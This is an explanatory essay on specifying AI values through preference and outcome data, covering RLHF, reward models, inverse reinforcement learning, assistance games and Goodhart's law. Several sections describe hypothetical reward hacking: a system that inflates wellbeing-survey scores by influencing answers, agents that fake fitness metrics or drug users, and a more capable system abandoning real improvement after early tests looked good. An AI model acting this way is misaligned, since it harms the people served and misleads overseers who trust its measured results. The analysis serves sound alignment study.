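# Specifying human values to AI systems by reference to preference and outcome data

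## What it means to specify values by reference to data

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The designer builds a system that infers people's values from data about them, instead of writing those values down herself. The data can include which of two answers people choose, how they rate a film, how long they live, and how satisfied they say they are with their lives. The designer still has to decide what the data represent, and researchers disagree about that.

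### Direct and indirect specification

An AI system that plans needs a way to rank the outcomes its actions could bring about. The standard way is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 50, 7 and 0 if only the order matters. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch takes this sense of utility from economics, where it is a numerical representation of a preference ordering. When actions have uncertain results, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because the system multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

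In direct specification, the programmer writes the utility function herself. This works for chess, where checkmate can be defined exactly in terms of the board. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) explains why it is much harder for a goal like happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a primitive term, so the programmer must define it. If she uses other human concepts, such as enjoyment, she must define those too, until every term is defined by mathematical operators and memory addresses.

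In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) argued that a short definition of human values would not come close enough, at least for a very capable system. He gives the example of a machine told to rid a human body of cancerous cells without harming that human. Nothing in the goal rules out stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects, or covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. The programmer can forbid each of these methods, but the system will then search for the nearest one still allowed, and she may not think of them all. As an example of an unforeseen method, Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

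His argument depends on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values have many components that can't be derived from a simple starting point, and that getting one of them wrong could destroy most of the value of the result. He does not defend this thesis in the report, and someone who thinks that values are fundamentally simple has less reason to give up on writing them down.

The alternative that Soares describes takes its model from cat recognition. Nobody can write out a formal criterion for spotting a cat in a video, yet programmers build systems that spot cats, by training them on labelled examples. An indirect specification of values works the same way. Instead of a utility function *u*, the designer supplies a body of data *D* and a learning procedure *L*, and the system pursues *L*(*D*), which is to say whatever the data indicate under that procedure. Her judgement has not left the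 process. It has moved from the content of *u* into the choice of *D* and *L*. (Data about actual people are only one thing a designer can point to. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity* gives another, namely what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.)

In Soares's sketch, such a learner builds a causal model of the world from its observations, uses the model to predict the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and takes the action that leads to the best one. It revises its ratings using labelled training data. Soares defines the value learning problem as how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. Intelligence alone does not solve this problem, because a machine could work out exactly what its makers had in mind and have no motive to do it. Similarly, people know that sexual pleasure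 evolved because it led to reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

Two proposals from 2001 anticipated this approach. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested training simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would then use the result, along with predicted measures such as health and wealth, as their values. Soares and others later disputed this suggestion. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposed that a system treat its highest goals as probabilistic hypotheses about something external to it, so that it would have reason to accept correction.

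### Data, referents and proxies

Preference data are records of what people choose, rank or rate, such as a shopper's choice between two jams or a viewer's star rating of a film. Developers of language models mostly collect them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes it, paid annotators say which of two model responses they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide the procedure into three stages. First, annotators compare responses. Next, a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs in place of a human judge, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, developers adjust the language model to score as highly as possible.

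Outcome data are measurements of the states that result from a choice or a policy. The diner's order for chips is preference data, while their cholesterol a year later is outcome data. Hersch lists many such measures that governments could use, including life expectancy, literacy rates and crime rates. Surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole also produce outcome data, but they are a borderline case because they record people's opinions.

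Preference data and outcome data both need a referent, the thing that someone uses a word, label or data set to pick out. A luggage tag's referent is the traveller, even if the ink has run. Soares treats finding the referent as a separate task from learning to classify. In his diamond example, programmers label possible outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system adopts a better physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so the system may rate every outcome the same, even though diamonds have not changed.

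Human labels can be ambiguous even before any change of physics. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Even if each annotator is consistent, the data set then uses one label for three different qualities, and an average across the annotators measures none of them.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as exam marks in place of what a pupil has learned. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Exam marks track learning fairly well until a school's funding depends on them and teachers start drilling pupils for the exam.

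Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a general reason to expect something similar from machines. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. A hospital with a fixed staff and a single target for waiting times, for example, can meet the target by shortening every consultation. Consultation length matters to patients, but it is one of the *n* − *k* variables that the target leaves out.

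### Evidence of a value, or part of it

Suppose a restaurant guest finishes the fish and likes it. His liking it is evidence that the fish was fresh, but he may have a cold, and a laboratory test could show that it wasn't. Liking the fish is also part of enjoying the dinner, so if the owner wants to know whether the guest enjoyed his dinner, there is no further fact for a laboratory to check.

On the evidential reading, a human response is evidence of a value that does not consist in that response, as when the owner asks guests about freshness. On the constitutive reading, the response is part of what makes the thing valuable. A guest who presses the wrong button on a feedback screen causes an error on either reading, because the record no longer matches what the guest liked. The readings differ over whether the liking itself is evidence of the value or part of it. This difference matters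 most for concepts such as "delicious", whose application seems to depend on who is tasting.

Economists and philosophers have argued over the same distinction about welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that people's choices are evidence of what is good for them when three conditions are met: they have true beliefs about the alternatives, they judge competently what is good for them, and they are choosing with their own good in view. Hersch tests these conditions with the example of water laced with arsenic. Someone who meets all three won't drink it, but someone who has never heard of arsenic or is too distressed to judge well may. Another person might drink it knowing it will kill her, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people are about to drink the same water. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*,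 use such failures to argue that welfare cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences, since false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them and people do not always choose for their own sake.

Defenders of the constitutive reading have a reply to at least the first failure. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends theories on which satisfying a preference constitutes welfare rather than merely indicating it. These theories count only informed preferences, so they exclude a preference for the drink that rests on ignorance of the arsenic. Hersch's main point is a problem for the evidential reading. Hausman decides when to trust choices by appealing to platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, but the same platitudes would also justify trusting life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy. When those measures favour one policy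 and people's choices favour another, the evidential account gives no reason to follow the choices.

The two readings have different implications for a designer when a system can change the people it learns from. Suppose a system finds a way to make guests like stale fish. If their liking was evidence of freshness, the system has only made that evidence unreliable and has achieved nothing. If their liking was part of the value, it is harder to say what went wrong, and the answer depends on whether the guests' old or new tastes have authority.

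### How researchers proceed in practice

Most published work does not choose between the readings. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers to find out what their writers take values to be. The team started with four heavily cited "seed" papers, published between 2017 and 2022, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of five annotators then read each remaining paper, using a fixed list of questions.

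| What the papers do | Share of the 94 papers | Annotators' agreement on the question | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Name no particular group whose values count | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
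| Treat values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By that standard, the findings on measurability and preferences are the firmest of the six, and the count for static values is close to worthless. The annotators agreed on static values about half the time. Their instructions also told them to mark values as static when a paper left changes in values unexplained, so a paper that never raised the subject could be counted with one that denied that values change. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the figures for the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%.

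The choice of sample also skews the result. All four seed papers deal with learning from human preferences, so the papers that cite them will include a lot of preference learning. The 82% describes that tradition and its most cited descendants, and a sample that started from machine ethics or law might look quite different. Smart and colleagues also did the annotation themselves, and they approached it as critics. One of their starting points was *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which opposes treating preferences as the basis of alignment. Still, the firmer figures are high enough that moderate annotation errors would not change the overall finding.

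Some researchers leave values undefined on purpose. In a 2023 paper quoted in the review, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI assume that researchers can align a superhuman model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. Long Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values more broadly.

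Using preference data to specify values requires inferring a preference from a response and then a value from that preference. Smart and colleagues criticize the second inference. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first, arguing that RLHF assumes each annotator has a preference about the responses on the screen and that the task captures it. They note that survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. An annotator who has to rate a routine greeting, for example, must enter a rating even if they have no preference.

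Four positions on what the data stand for run through the literature:

- Values are what people prefer, perhaps after correction for ignorance and error, and preference data define the target.
- Values show up in how people fare, and measured outcomes define the target.
- Both kinds of data are evidence of something else, which the system has to find.
- Some value concepts depend on a perceiver, so that human responses belong to what the concept picks out.

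Each of them has to deal with three disputed questions:

- Do the data single out one set of values, or do several sets fit equally well?
- Whose responses count, and at what time?
- Do systems that train on the data learn the value, or do they learn to predict the rating?

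## The case for defining values by people's preferences

Suppose a city uses an AI system to plan its parks. The designer could decide for herself how many football pitches a quiet garden is worth, or she could find out what residents prefer and have the system provide it. Some people think she should defer to the residents, and that designers should defer to people's preferences in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls this view preferentism, a term from the philosophy of welfare, and rejects it.

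The main argument for preferentism is that people are the best authorities on what matters to them. A resident may be wrong about what a garden costs or how often she would visit it, but nobody is better placed than she is to say how much quiet matters to her. To overrule her, the designer needs a theory of what makes a life go well, and residents who reject that theory still have to live with its results. Choices also have the advantage that anyone can observe them. Two engineers who disagree about the nature of happiness can still agree that 60% of visitors took the shaded path, and someone who distrusts them both can check by counting the visitors.

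### Definitional accuracy

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) make a very strong version of the argument from authority in their post *Human-AI Complementarity*. They work with a Google DeepMind team that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose output is becoming hard to check. They write that human values define a slice of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)". They add that human values keep evolving, and that a system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

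This claim is about what makes something a human value. A value that no human held, or would endorse even after careful thought, would not be a human value, however well a machine argued for it. English speakers have the same kind of authority over the word "sofa". If they all began to use it for armchairs too, it would mean armchairs too, but any one of them could still misread a label in a furniture shop. The claim likewise allows for raters' mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or preferring a medical answer because of a false belief. Bridgers and colleagues plainly accept that raters make mistakes, since their project starts from the trouble people have in verifying AI outputs and giving good feedback.

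Charlie Steiner replied to Bridgers and colleagues that definitional accuracy is a convenient assumption on easy problems but breaks down on hard ones, because people's answers do not always give direct access to some underlying truth. Whether someone says it is worse to lose a language or a species may depend on how the question is worded. People's authority over the answer matters little if they have no settled answer to report. Even a system able to predict what a careful committee would conclude could not replace the committee, because checking the prediction requires asking people. People therefore keep final authority over what their values are, even though any particular click or rating can be corrected.

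Defining human values by people's preferences doesn't show that those values are good. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, grants that preferences can be coherent and locally legitimate but argues that they still frequently drive societies toward dysfunction and collapse. It concludes that developers should not align AI to aggregated human preferences at all. A preferentist who rejects this conclusion has to say who would overrule people's preferences, and on what authority.

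### From choices to utilities

Preferentists need a way to turn what people do into something a machine can maximise. Economists use revealed preference, which *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces to Paul Samuelson. They assume that people choose what they prefer, so an observer can infer their preferences from their choices. If Ana chooses tea over coffee and coffee over water, she must also choose tea over water, or her choices form a cycle that no utility function can represent. Representation theorems, the most famous of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, state the conditions under which a utility function can represent a preference ordering.

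Ana's ranking alone doesn't show how much more she likes tea than coffee, but her choices involving gambles can. She chooses between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability *p* and water otherwise, and *p* is raised until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 0.4, then coffee scores 0.4 on a scale where water is 0 and tea is 1.

Real people are less tidy. Someone who prefers tea will sometimes order coffee, so alignment researchers usually assume what they call Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of choosing an option *c* grows exponentially with its expected utility:

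P(*c*) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two drinks differ in utility by 1, she picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3.

This formula treats mistakes as random noise, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they answer differently when the same option is worded differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as "resource rational", meaning that they use limited time and attention about as well as they can. A system with such a model can infer a person's goal from a failed plan and give more weight to choices she made after long thought. A preferentist can accept this, since it improves how the system infers preferences without replacing them. It helps less when people's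 options are limited. Li points out that people's surroundings can keep them from acting on their values. If a commuter drives because her village has no bus, her driving reveals little about her concern for the climate.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

Ordering a drink is one choice, but driving across a city takes hundreds, and each turn changes which turns are available next. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the system learns to act so that the numbers add up to as much as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, begins with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For a driver, the procedure goes roughly like this:

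1. Describe the environment as a set of states (the road she is on), actions (the road she takes next) and the state that each action leads to.
2. Record her trips.
3. Guess a reward function, such as −1 for every minute and −2 for every litre of fuel, and compute the trips that would maximise it.
4. Compare these trips with hers, adjust the guess to shrink the difference, and repeat.

Many reward functions can fit the same set of a person's trips, which is a serious difficulty. A reward that depends only on the present state and action also cannot express her wish to keep a promise, unless the state description records that she made one.

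A robot that infers Ana's reward by watching her fetch coffee every morning, and then adopts that reward as its own, might learn to fetch coffee for itself. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed an alternative called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or the assistance game, in which the person and the machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does.

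This gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Suppose it assigns equal probability to Ana wanting coffee and wanting tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −10, and a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. Bringing a drink at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, while asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine asks. Once it is more than 95% sure, bringing the drink has the higher expected value and the questions stop. This spares Ana needless interruptions, but it is worrying if the machine's confidence is unjustified. Because Ana knows that the machine is learning from her, she may also do better to teach it, perhaps by putting the tea away in an exaggerated way, than to act as if it were not there.

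The assistance game is probably the purest form of preferentism in AI, because the designer writes down no values and the machine's only goals are Ana's.

### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

An observer learns little from demonstrations about options that people never take. If a driver always takes route A when B and C are also open, the observer cannot tell whether she prefers B or C. Developers of language models need this kind of information because they want to rank answers that no person would have written, which is why RLHF relies on comparisons.

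Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such comparisons in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the probability that one option beats another depends on the gap between their scores. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time.

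| Comparison | Win rate | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73% (observed) | about 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 88% (observed) | about 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| A against C | 95% (predicted) | about 20 to 1 | 3 |

Nobody has compared A with C, but the model can still predict the result because gaps add up. The gap between them is 1 + 2 = 3, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. The equivalent odds are 2.7 times 7.4, or about 20 to 1.

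Only the gaps between scores matter. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit the table, and so do 103, 102 and 100, because adding 100 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(100), which cancels. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether A, B and C are all good answers or all terrible ones. The size of a gap also may not match how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A gap of 1 between A and B means only that people pick A 73% of the time. If everyone slightly preferred A and always chose it, A would win every comparison, and no finite gap would be large enough to fit that result.

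To train a reward model, developers replace the list of scores with a neural network that scores any answer it is given. For each rated pair, the network scores both answers, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise that probability. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. If the network scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, and if it scored the chosen answer 1 point lower, the penalty is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. After enough pairs, the network can score answers that nobody has rated, though a language model trained on these scores may find answers that score well but are not good.

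Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities, so that training raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to that of the rejected one.

### Learning values by name

All these methods reduce a person's reasons to one number. In two studies, a team led by Andrés Holgado-Sánchez of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos tried to recover named values from people's preferences, along with the weight each person gives them. Anyone could then inspect and dispute the result.

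*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides learning an agent's values into two steps. The system first learns what each value means in a given setting from comparisons on that value alone, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that explain a particular agent's behaviour. In the paper's running example, a short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the slower motorway route even though she cares more about speed than sustainability. An observer who ranked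 her values from this trip alone would wrongly put sustainability first.

The team tested the method on two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (good practice, including its own safety) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In Roadworld, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments that the researchers took from a map of Shanghai, and they weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The team gave each simulated agent a set of weights, ran the method ten times, and checked the learned values on 1,000 random pairs of action sequences. Here are four of the sixteen agents:

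| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Firefighters | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
| Roadworld | 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The last driver gave no weight to sustainability, but the method estimated a weight of about 15%. The driver's routes did not reveal the error, because fast roads in Roadworld also save fuel, so different weights lead to the same trips.

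These figures show that the method can recover a value system of the kind it assumes. The researchers wrote the values into the simulations and used them to compute exactly how much better one sequence was than another, which no human rater could report. The agents acted almost entirely on their values. For the second step, the algorithm worked from each agent's complete policy, whereas in practice it would have only a sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data.

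*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses less precise data and applies the approach to groups. Each simulated agent says only whether it prefers the first sequence, prefers the second, or is indifferent, and the algorithm clusters agents with similar weights. In a smaller Firefighters simulation with 15 agents and five true value systems, it found four clusters in eight runs out of ten and five in the other two. The weights of an agent's cluster predicted 96.8% of that agent's preferences on new pairs, against 92.2% for an existing algorithm. In a harder driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 value systems, the algorithm grouped the agents into four to six clusters and predicted 90.8% of their preferences, against 89.0% for the existing algorithm. It also had trouble learning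 what comfort meant, and its comfort rankings matched the agents' about 75% of the time, compared with 88% for safety.

In both studies the researchers named the values in advance and assumed that everyone roughly agrees on what the names mean. They also assumed that a person's values combine by weighted addition, so that enough of one always makes up for a shortage of another. Critics of preferentism dispute that last assumption and doubt that preferences could have supplied the meanings of the names.

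### Thick values and hard choices

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "honest" do. "Good" and "bad" are thin, because calling something bad says almost nothing about what it is like. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, preference is about as thin as a concept can get, because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. Suppose two raters both prefer answer A to answer B, one because A is honest and the other because A is short. Their rankings are the same, but they would disagree when choosing between a short lie and a long truth. A system that has only the rankings is therefore likely to extend them to new cases in ways that one of the raters would reject.

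Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the obvious remedy, treating honesty and similar qualities as features of an answer and learning a weight for each, underestimates what it takes to apply such concepts. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with what is already known in its field. To judge whether an action is helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. A system can't measure novelty or helpfulness from the surface features of the paper or action.

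Their other objection is that some values do not trade off against each other. They give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A standard test is to improve one option slightly, say with a small relocation grant. If the two options had been exactly equal, she would now prefer the one with the grant, but she may well be as torn as before. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such cases do not seem rare. Li cites a 2019 study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

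The Bradley-Terry model has the same problem. If people who are torn between answers A and B split evenly, the model puts the gap between the answers at 0, just as it would for two identical answers. If an improved version of A then beats the original 95% of the time, a gap of about 3, the model predicts that it also beats B 95% of the time. But people who can't compare A with B may still split evenly between the improved version and B, which would make the prediction badly wrong.

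### The preferentist reply

Preferentists have a good answer on trade-offs. The emigrant's dilemma shows that a single number is a poor way to record her preferences, not that someone else should decide for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list representations that allow for gaps, such as utilities that are ranges instead of points. If staying is worth between 4 and 8 to her and leaving between 3 and 9, the ranges overlap and neither option ranks above the other, even if a small grant raises one range by 0.1. A system that found such an overlap could hand the decision back to her. This approach is still preferentist, since the ranges record what she prefers. It does not justify current practice, though, because ordinary reward models give every answer a single score.

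The reply about thick content is that people can have preferences about honesty itself, and a system does not have to learn what honesty is from rankings alone. Language models seem to learn much of the meaning of evaluative words from text, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow. Preference data would then only have to show how much honesty matters to someone compared with, for example, tact. The two-step method in the 2026 simulations works this way. But judging that one answer is more honest than another is different from preferring it, since a con man can judge correctly and still prefer the lie. A designer who relies on such judgements is using people's grasp of their own concepts as well as their preferences. That is compatible with Bridgers and colleagues' claim, which was about human authority over human values in general, but it gives up the idea that preference data are enough.

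Preferentists can also appeal to informed preferences instead of actual ones. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) answers five objections to theories that count only informed preferences. Two of the objections matter for AI: that the theories presuppose a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and that nobody could feasibly reconstruct people's informed preferences. The article concludes that philosophers and economists are justified in relying on informed preferences, though it does not rule out significant conceptual and practical challenges. The practical challenges are acute for an AI designer, because her data are the clicks of ordinary, partly informed people and she has to decide which gaps in their knowledge to correct. As she corrects more of them, it becomes harder for her to claim that she has imposed nothing on these people.

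Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them. The parties could agree on a standard that some of them would not have picked, as people often do with rules. A nurse may dislike a hospital's rule on double-checking doses and still agree that she should follow it. This is a reply to preferentists who ask how the parties could settle on a standard except by saying which one they prefer.

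More recent critics concentrate on where preferences come from. According to Li's summary, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, warns that aligning AI to thin values can entrench norms that grew out of manipulation, addiction or imbalances of power, and calls for each value in a system to carry some justification. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that people partly construct their preferences while they interact with a system, so a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. This challenges the basic premise of the argument from authority, that a preference is the person's own.

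## The case for defining values by measured outcomes

If an AI system can change what people want, its designer may do better to measure how people fare than what they prefer. Medicine already works this way. Researchers testing a blood-pressure drug count strokes and deaths, and regulators don't base approval on whether patients like the taste.

Most choices involve a prediction, and outcome data can show whether it was right. A man who buys a mattress predicts that he will sleep well on it. He may have been tired when he chose it, misled by a salesman, or tempted by a discount that was about to end. If the mattress gives him backache, the sales record still shows a preference for it, while a record of his sleep shows that he made a mistake. Finding out how he slept is also much easier than working out what he would have preferred had he been well informed.

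Outcome data also cover people who had no say in a decision. If a driver takes a route past a school, we can infer something about her preferences but nothing about the children's lungs. Hospital records, however, include the children's asthma cases.

The weak point of this approach is the choice of outcomes. A designer who scores a mountaineer's life by its expected length overrules her decision to knowingly risk an early death, and this is the kind of overruling preferentists object to. How serious this problem is depends on what the designer measures.

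### Physical states, behaviour and self-reports

Some outcome measures record physical states, such as blood pressure or hours of sleep. Others record behaviour, such as how long people stay on a website (engagement) or whether they come back to it (retention). Self-reports record what people say about how things have gone, as in life satisfaction ratings or hotel reviews.

Physical measures don't depend on anyone's opinion, which makes them attractive as rewards for a machine. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose training agents on such measures. If a user asks for help getting fit, the reward could combine her heart rate, her hours of sleep and the steps she takes. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that an agent could collect this reward by strapping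 the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, forcing her to exercise without end, or drugging her so that she sleeps. A better sensor would fix the paint shaker problem but not the forced exercise, because those steps are real and correctly measured. Silver and Sutton suggest that feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, could correct the reward over time, but self-reports would then determine how the physical measures are used.

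Behavioural data is easy to collect, and companies gather billions of measurements. It is also hard to separate from preference data, since staying on a website is a choice. Critics of engagement data usually object that it records impulsive choices that people would reject on reflection. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this objection on Twitter, which ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, repost or linger.

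In February 2023 the team recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The team reported differences in units of standard deviation, which are based on how widely the answers normally vary.

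The complaint held up for political tweets. Users valued those chosen by the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological list, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For tweets overall, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. The ranking made users both angrier (by 0.27) and happier (by 0.12), so a designer who scored it by its effect on mood would have to decide how to weigh happiness against anger.

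Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each user from the ten tweets the user said they valued most. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Reflection apparently did not make people want to hear from their opponents, though the pool of about twenty tweets per user may have contained few civil ones. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each timeline at a single moment.

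Self-reports come closest to measuring what most people mean by doing well. A woman with good blood pressure and a regular gym habit may be miserable, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her. But her answer is a human response, just as her choice of gym was, so a designer who relies on self-reports partly returns to preferentism. The woman is now judging a life she has lived instead of one she expects, which avoids errors of prediction, but she may misremember, tell the interviewer what he wants to hear, or answer according to her mood that morning.

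### What happens when a system maximises a wellbeing score

Suppose a city gives a system 100 units of effort and tells it to raise residents' average score on a wellbeing survey. Raising the score by one point takes 10 units if the system improves people's lives, but only 1 unit if it influences their answers, perhaps by sending out the survey on the first sunny day of spring.

| Effort spent on lives | Effort spent on answers | Points from better lives | Points from influenced answers | Total gain in score |
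|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the system spends *x* units on lives, the score rises by *x*/10 + (100 − *x*), or 100 − 0.9*x*, which is highest when *x* is 0. A system that maximises the score therefore spends nothing on improving lives, which is a simple example of Goodhart's law.

The city could limit the damage by capping the points that influence can add. With a cap of 30, the system spends 30 units on influence and the other 70 on improving lives, so the score rises by 37 points, 7 of which come from better lives. Auditors could also make each point of influence take more units, but in this example that achieves nothing until a point takes more than 10 units, when the system switches entirely to improving lives.

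The same arithmetic makes early tests misleading. Suppose a weak system is so bad at persuasion that it needs 20 units of effort to raise the score by one point through influencing answers. It will put all its effort into improving residents' lives, and the city will see the score and their lives improve together. If a later version is persuasive enough to need only 1 unit per point, it will stop improving residents' lives and influence their answers instead, even though its goal hasn't changed.

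### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed hard-wiring the recognition of happy faces and voices into machines as their basic values, an idea he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about for years. Hibbard wanted an alternative to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he thought rules are always ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so that they would not simply pursue immediate smiles. He warned against reducing the goal to average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

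Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the physical power to make them. In his reply, Hibbard (2003) compared the machine to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values much more about her. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise come to connect happiness with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and drug addiction with unhappiness. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of value grounded in something observable.

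He was right about how far the argument reaches, but that is a reason to worry about the other definitions too. The comparison with a baby is weaker than it looks, because a machine can understand happy families without being motivated to promote them.

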